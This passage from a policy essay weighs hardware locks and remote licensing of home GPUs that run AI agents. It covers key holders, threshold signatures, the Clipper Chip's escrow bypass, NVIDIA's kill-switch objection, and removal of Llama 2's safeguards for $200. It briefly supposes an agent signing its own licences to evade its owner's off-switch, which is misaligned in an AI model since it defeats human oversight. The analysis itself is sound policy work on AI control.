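The other reading is that owners of old chips stay independent but fall further behind. Six years after the lock arrives, a new machine is 4.8 times as fast as the last unlocked one. Better algorithms help both machines, so they don't close the gap. Recent small models also get their good results partly by writing a lot before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen 3.8 27B took 28.8 minutes per task on its index, at 64 tokens a second. If writing took up nearly all of those 28.8 minutes, a home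 machine running at 20 tokens a second would need about an hour and a half per task, and one 4.8 times slower than that would need more than seven hours.

Both readings can be true of the same machine, depending on what its agent does. Sorting email is a fixed job, and an old computer that can do it does not get worse at it when newer computers appear. An agent that bargains with a seller's agent, or protects its owner's accounts against an attacker's, has to keep up with its opponent. The owner of an unlocked machine could run the first kind of agent for as long as the hardware lasted, but might feel pressure to accept a lock for the second.

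This is a problem for the safety case, because some dangerous acts need only a fixed level of ability, and old machines will be able to do more as models improve. If small models keep trailing the frontier by less than a year, a good gaming computer bought in December 2026 could by the end of 2027 run a model that matches today's best on public tests. Even on the fast schedule, the first locked home machines would not go on sale until mid-2028.

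Old unlocked machines can delay an override, but they eventually break, and nobody can replace them with new unlocked ones if every maker has adopted the lock. A large maker outside the scheme could keep supplying unlocked machines, so it would be a greater obstacle to a lasting override.

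## The argument over who should hold the key

If most homes ended up with locked chips, someone would have to decide whose agents may run. Bill Foster, the congressman who plans a bill on operating licences, sees this as a benefit. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk mainly about large arrays of chips, Foster (2025) hoped that licensing would give AI safety conferences a purpose, because governments would have to agree on the conditions for operating a GPU. Opponents of an outside key think that only the owner of a personal machine should decide whose agents may run on it.

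### Power over an agent as power over a person

A personal agent may handle its owner's letters, bank accounts and plans, so anyone who can stop it can disrupt many parts of the owner's life at once. A bank can already freeze a customer's account, and a phone company can cut off her line, but she can usually find another way to complain. If one agent pays her bills, keeps her diary and drafts her complaints, stopping it also takes away her usual way to complain.

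The strength of this argument depends on how much the owner relies on her agent. Losing an agent that only writes a morning news brief is a nuisance, but the loss could be serious if she is nearly blind and it reads her post to her. A simple lock would let the key holder withhold the agent or attach conditions to renewal, but not read her letters.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom (unrelated to the American party) explains why such a power might matter even if nobody used it. Pettit argues that people are less free when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, which he calls domination. This differs from the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. His counterexample to that view is a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any time, so the slave has to stay in his favour. By Pettit's standard,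 an owner whose licence always arrived on time would still be less free if the key holder could refuse it at will. She might keep her agent out of a campaign against the key holder for fear of losing her licence, and that choice would not appear in any record of refusals.

One objection is that everyone depends on people who could harm them, such as the police or the electricity company. Pettit replies that a power does not dominate people who can effectively control it, for example through laws, courts and elections. His theory is therefore an argument only against an unchecked key holder. To check the key holder, an owner must be able to make it justify a refusal, and to get the refusal overturned if the reasons are bad. The theory also gives some support to those who want an outside key, since a criminal whose agent can ruin people at will has unchecked power over them too.

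### Control of many agents

Whoever holds the key to millions of agents could use it to stay in power. Sastry and colleagues describe control over computation as fairly widely distributed now, and warn that centralising it could entrench inequality and suppress dissent. They also warn that companies might try to use the state's new powers for their own ends. Before an election, a government could let its supporters' agents keep writing to voters while its opponents' agents stopped one by one, apparently because of technical faults. A chipmaker with the key could make users of a rival's agent software wait longer for their licences.

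The history of internet shutdowns suggests that some governments would be willing to use an override against their opponents, though they would still need to know which chips belonged to them. The danger would grow if newspapers, campaigns and lawyers came to depend on agents for most of their work.

Petrie and colleagues reply in their 2024 interim report that a determined government could get similar control by simpler means. It could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips, then order those companies to monitor their customers. This is a good reply for data centres, where a company already stands between the chip and the user. A home user has no such company in between, so a lock would give the government a power it does not have now. The report's defence also depends on keeping the mechanisms off personal devices.

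### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues against an outside key on security grounds. The company says a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it would create a single point of failure. It notes that its GPUs are also used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA does accept optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe function.

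NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers who fear an American switch may buy from a rival.

Part of NVIDIA's statement doesn't apply to the locks researchers have proposed. NVIDIA says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, but researchers have published their designs, and Petrie and colleagues want theirs to be open source. NVIDIA also already has a dangerous key, which it uses to sign its firmware. Anyone who stole it could write malicious firmware that genuine cards would accept.

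The objection is still sound in one important respect, because a licensing system would add a new target and owners could not protect themselves by ignoring it. An owner who distrusts a firmware update can usually decline it and keep using the card, but a locked card would not run without a licence.

The statement also says that monitoring software should run with the user's knowledge and consent. Fifteen months later, NVIDIA announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run its location software. Those companies will know the software is running, but it is debatable whether a company that needs NVIDIA's chips can freely consent to it.

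### The Clipper Chip

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T at the time, gives a personal account of it in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). AT&T had announced a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip that encrypted calls but let the police decrypt them. The government persuaded AT&T to use this chip instead, and agreed to buy a large number of the devices at more than $1,000 each.

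Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, called a unit key. The government kept a copy in two shares, held by two agencies, and needed both to reconstruct it. For each call, the two devices agreed on a temporary session key that encrypted the conversation. They also sent a 128-bit package containing:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits);
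- a checksum, a number for checking that the package was valid (16 bits).

The police could record a call, read the serial number from the package and ask the agencies for the two shares of the unit key. With that key, they could recover the session key and decrypt the conversation. They would first have to present a court warrant, The New York Times (1994) reported.

A chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid package. But the receiving chip did not know the other chip's unit key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and Blaze realised that a user could feed random packages to a chip until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The other device would then accept the call and the encryption would work normally, but the package would be useless to the police.

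The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had worked on the chip with the NSA, replied in June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. The statement points out that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, and that by Blaze's own figure the trick took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. It adds that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably use a different device. This was a fair defence of the chip's engineering, but it also admitted a weakness in the whole plan, since the criminals it was meant to catch could avoid a voluntary scheme.

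Only AT&T ever made a full product with Clipper. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on the plan and relaxed its export rules on encryption. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even without the flaw he found, because the government would have had to protect a growing database of keys, and Clipper required expensive hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

The police seem to have managed without the key. In the latest annual report Blaze had, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from recovering evidence. Those figures predate end-to-end encryption in the most popular messaging apps, so they are weaker evidence about wiretaps today.

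Clipper differs from a chip licence because it gave the government access to conversations, whereas a licence only lets a chip run. Petrie's main off-switch design also needs no database of secret keys. The market might not defeat a chip lock as it did Clipper, because free software can't replace a locked GPU. Clipper's divided key is more relevant. Dividing the key protected against a thief in one agency, but critics still asked why they should trust the government, which controlled both shares.

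### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

The best argument for letting a chipmaker or state hold a key is that an agent can harm people who had no say in whether it ran. Its owner can accept risks to their own money and files, but can't accept them for a pensioner the agent defrauds or a town whose water supply it attacks.

This justifies some outside power over dangerous agents, but not necessarily over chips. *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers legal liability as an alternative. Buterin would make people pay for the damage their AI systems cause, and thinks holding users liable gives the best incentives because they decide how to use a system. He also suggests holding owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it.

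Liability works badly if the user is anonymous or too poor to pay, or if the harm is too great for any payment to repair. The case for acting in advance is therefore strongest for catastrophes. Banks and the police can intervene in ordinary fraud without an override in everyone's computer.

Supporters can also point out that states already license explosives and radioactive materials. But households use graphics cards for games, films and schoolwork, whereas most have no use for explosives. A permit to buy explosives also doesn't usually let an official disable them remotely every month. Sastry and colleagues write that groups commonly try to evade controls on such materials, though this doesn't make the controls useless.

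A better reason to worry about home machines is that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU, after which the model answered most harmful requests. That makes an outside override more attractive. But Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on computing power work less well at such a small scale, so the override would also be harder to enforce.

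### Wider access through verifiable hardware

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that hardware controls could give more people access to AI. In their view, wide access makes misuse and theft more likely, while tight restrictions hold back innovation and concentrate power. If a chip could prove that its user was following the rules, without revealing the user's data, governments would have less reason to forbid its sale. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to develop the guarantee processor and its sealed enclosure.

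They compare the technology to the odometer. Before odometers, buyers were reluctant to trust used-car sellers, and a reliable mileage reading helped the honest ones. The analogy works well for verification. For example, a small company could prove that it ran an unaltered model and win customers who would otherwise trust only a large company.

Unlike an odometer, Ammann and Dalrymple's design can also enforce rules, and those rules can change after the sale. To gain access today, a buyer would have to accept restrictions that have not been written yet.

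The value of that bargain depends on what the buyer could get without it. A company in a country that cannot otherwise import advanced chips might accept locked ones. Someone buying a graphics card in a shop can already get an unlocked one, so a lock would give them no extra access. The argument would apply to home machines only if governments were otherwise going to ban or ration them.

### Five key holders, three signatures

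One way to restrain a key holder is to divide the power. Suppose a chipmaker, a data-protection regulator, a court service, a university and a consumers' association each hold a key to home machines, and a licence needs signatures from any three of them. Suppose also that all five know which chip belongs to whom.

A woman uses her agent to help write a newsletter about corruption in the interior ministry. The ministry asks the five key holders to refuse her next licence. The chipmaker agrees because it wants government contracts, but the other four sign the licence, so her agent keeps running.

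Over the next few years, the government puts an ally in charge of the regulator, moves the court service into the interior ministry and threatens the university's funding. When the ministry repeats its request, these three holders refuse to sign a new licence for her agent, and the two remaining signatures are not enough. Her agent stops when its current licence runs out, although nobody has changed the chip or the three-of-five rule. The government can also provide three signatures without the other holders, so it can keep its own agents running.

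Some invented probabilities show how much independence matters. Suppose that a key holder gives in to an improper request one time in ten. With a single holder, the owner loses her licence in 10 percent of such cases. If three of five independent holders must give in before she loses it, the risk falls to about 0.9 percent. If one government controls two of the five and they always act together, the risk rises to 2.8 percent. If it controls three, the risk is 10 percent again, because the other two can't change the outcome.

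If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop a machine by refusing to sign.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| One key holder | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Any one of five | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| The example above | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Foster's proposal | 4 of 6 | 3 |
| Buterin's proposal | 3 of 3 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a thief or a corrupt official to issue licences, but easier for a few holders to stop someone's agent by refusing to sign. Letting any one of five holders sign would protect owners best against refusal, but it would also let a thief with a single key run anything.

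Foster suggested six countries as key holders, chosen from those that control essential parts of the chip supply chain. He wanted to avoid relying on any one government, including his own, partly because one of them, such as Taiwan's, might not survive a war. His plan would stop an American president from deciding alone, but the key holders would not be accountable to an owner in Brazil, who would need their licences but have no vote in any of the six countries.

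### Signatures that cover every machine

Buterin proposes a different restraint for large-scale AI hardware. Three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would each sign a message once a week to keep the chips running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one machine without stopping all of them. He wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

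This would protect the newsletter writer from being singled out, but it would be useless against a single fraudulent agent. Any one of the three bodies could also halt every covered chip by refusing to sign.

Buterin exempts consumer hardware, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to it. That seems optimistic, because most home computers are online every day and could collect the signatures without their owners noticing. He also calls the scheme a stopgap, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

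### Open designs and public logs

Publishing the design would let independent experts look for hidden functions. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so outsiders could not judge it properly. Petrie and colleagues would even let owners compile the guarantee processor's firmware from public source code.

An owner would still have to trust that the factory had followed the published design. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips, which would make widespread tampering risky for the maker but could not show that the chip in a particular owner's computer matched the design. Even a chip that did match would stop working if the key holder unfairly refused a licence.

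A public log could help expose unfair refusals if it recorded what the key holder does. Petrie suggests that future security blocks could log the computations they allow, but such a log would help a regulator check on owners. A list of issued licences would not be enough either, because a refusal produces no signature to list. The log would have to record every request as it arrived, so that anyone could count those that received no answer. It could protect privacy by using random numbers instead of names. Journalists might then notice a rise in refusals, but the log could not restart anyone's agent.

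### Long licences and court orders

A long licence gives an owner who is refused renewal time to appeal. Foster mentioned six-month licences for data-centre chips. If a court needs 60 days to decide an appeal and the key holder announces the refusal at a random point in a 180-day licence, two-thirds of owners would get a decision before their agents stopped. With a 30-day licence, every agent would stop before the court decided. A long licence would also let a fraudster's agents keep running after a refusal.

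Even six-month licences leave the key holder with influence. Foster describes renewal as a chance to deal with an operator that has stopped reporting its activities, and gives the example of Elon Musk deciding that the rules do not apply to him. Renewal may be a good way to handle the owner of 100,000 GPUs, but someone with one graphics card has far less bargaining power.

Requiring a court order would let owners contest the reasons for refusing to renew a licence. Clipper's warrant rule would not transfer directly, because it limited what the police could do, and a key holder can stop a machine simply by not renewing its licence. The law would have to require the key holder to renew every licence unless a court had ordered otherwise. It could allow a refusal of a few days in an emergency, with a hearing soon afterwards.

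A key holder might still ignore the court. In case that happens, the chipmaker could build in a second public key and give the matching private key to the court, which could then issue a licence itself. This would work only if the court were independent, and it would add a second private key that could be stolen.

### An exemption for personal machines

Exempting personal machines would protect owners better than rules on how an override may be used, because no chipmaker or state would have an override on those machines. Sastry and colleagues think regulators can fairly easily tell large-scale AI from consumer computing. In 2024 they estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million in rented computing power, far more than any household could afford.

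But limits based on size or cost can become outdated. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that DeepSeek later trained a leading model for $6 million. To keep covering such models, regulators would have to lower the limit, perhaps repeatedly.

Petrie and colleagues propose permanent fallback firmware, which would be harder to take away than a legal exemption because it would stay available on chips already sold, though a new law could still require different chips. Either kind of exemption would leave harmful home agents running, so their victims would have to rely on other protections.

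### A key held by the owner

An owner could also hold the key. The lock would then give nobody an override, but it could still help against theft. O'Gara and colleagues suggest expiring licences to make stolen chips less valuable, and a home owner could use them for the same purpose. If a burglar took the computer, the owner would stop signing licences and its GPU would soon stop working. Similarly, as AI Frontiers notes, owners can already disable a stolen iPhone remotely.

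An owner could use the same key to halt an agent that had gone wrong while they were away. They would need to keep the key on a separate device, because an agent with access to it might sign its own licences. An owner who worried about illness or losing the device could give spare keys to a relative and a friend, and set the chip to accept any two of the three signatures.

None of this would stop an owner who wanted the agent to do harm.
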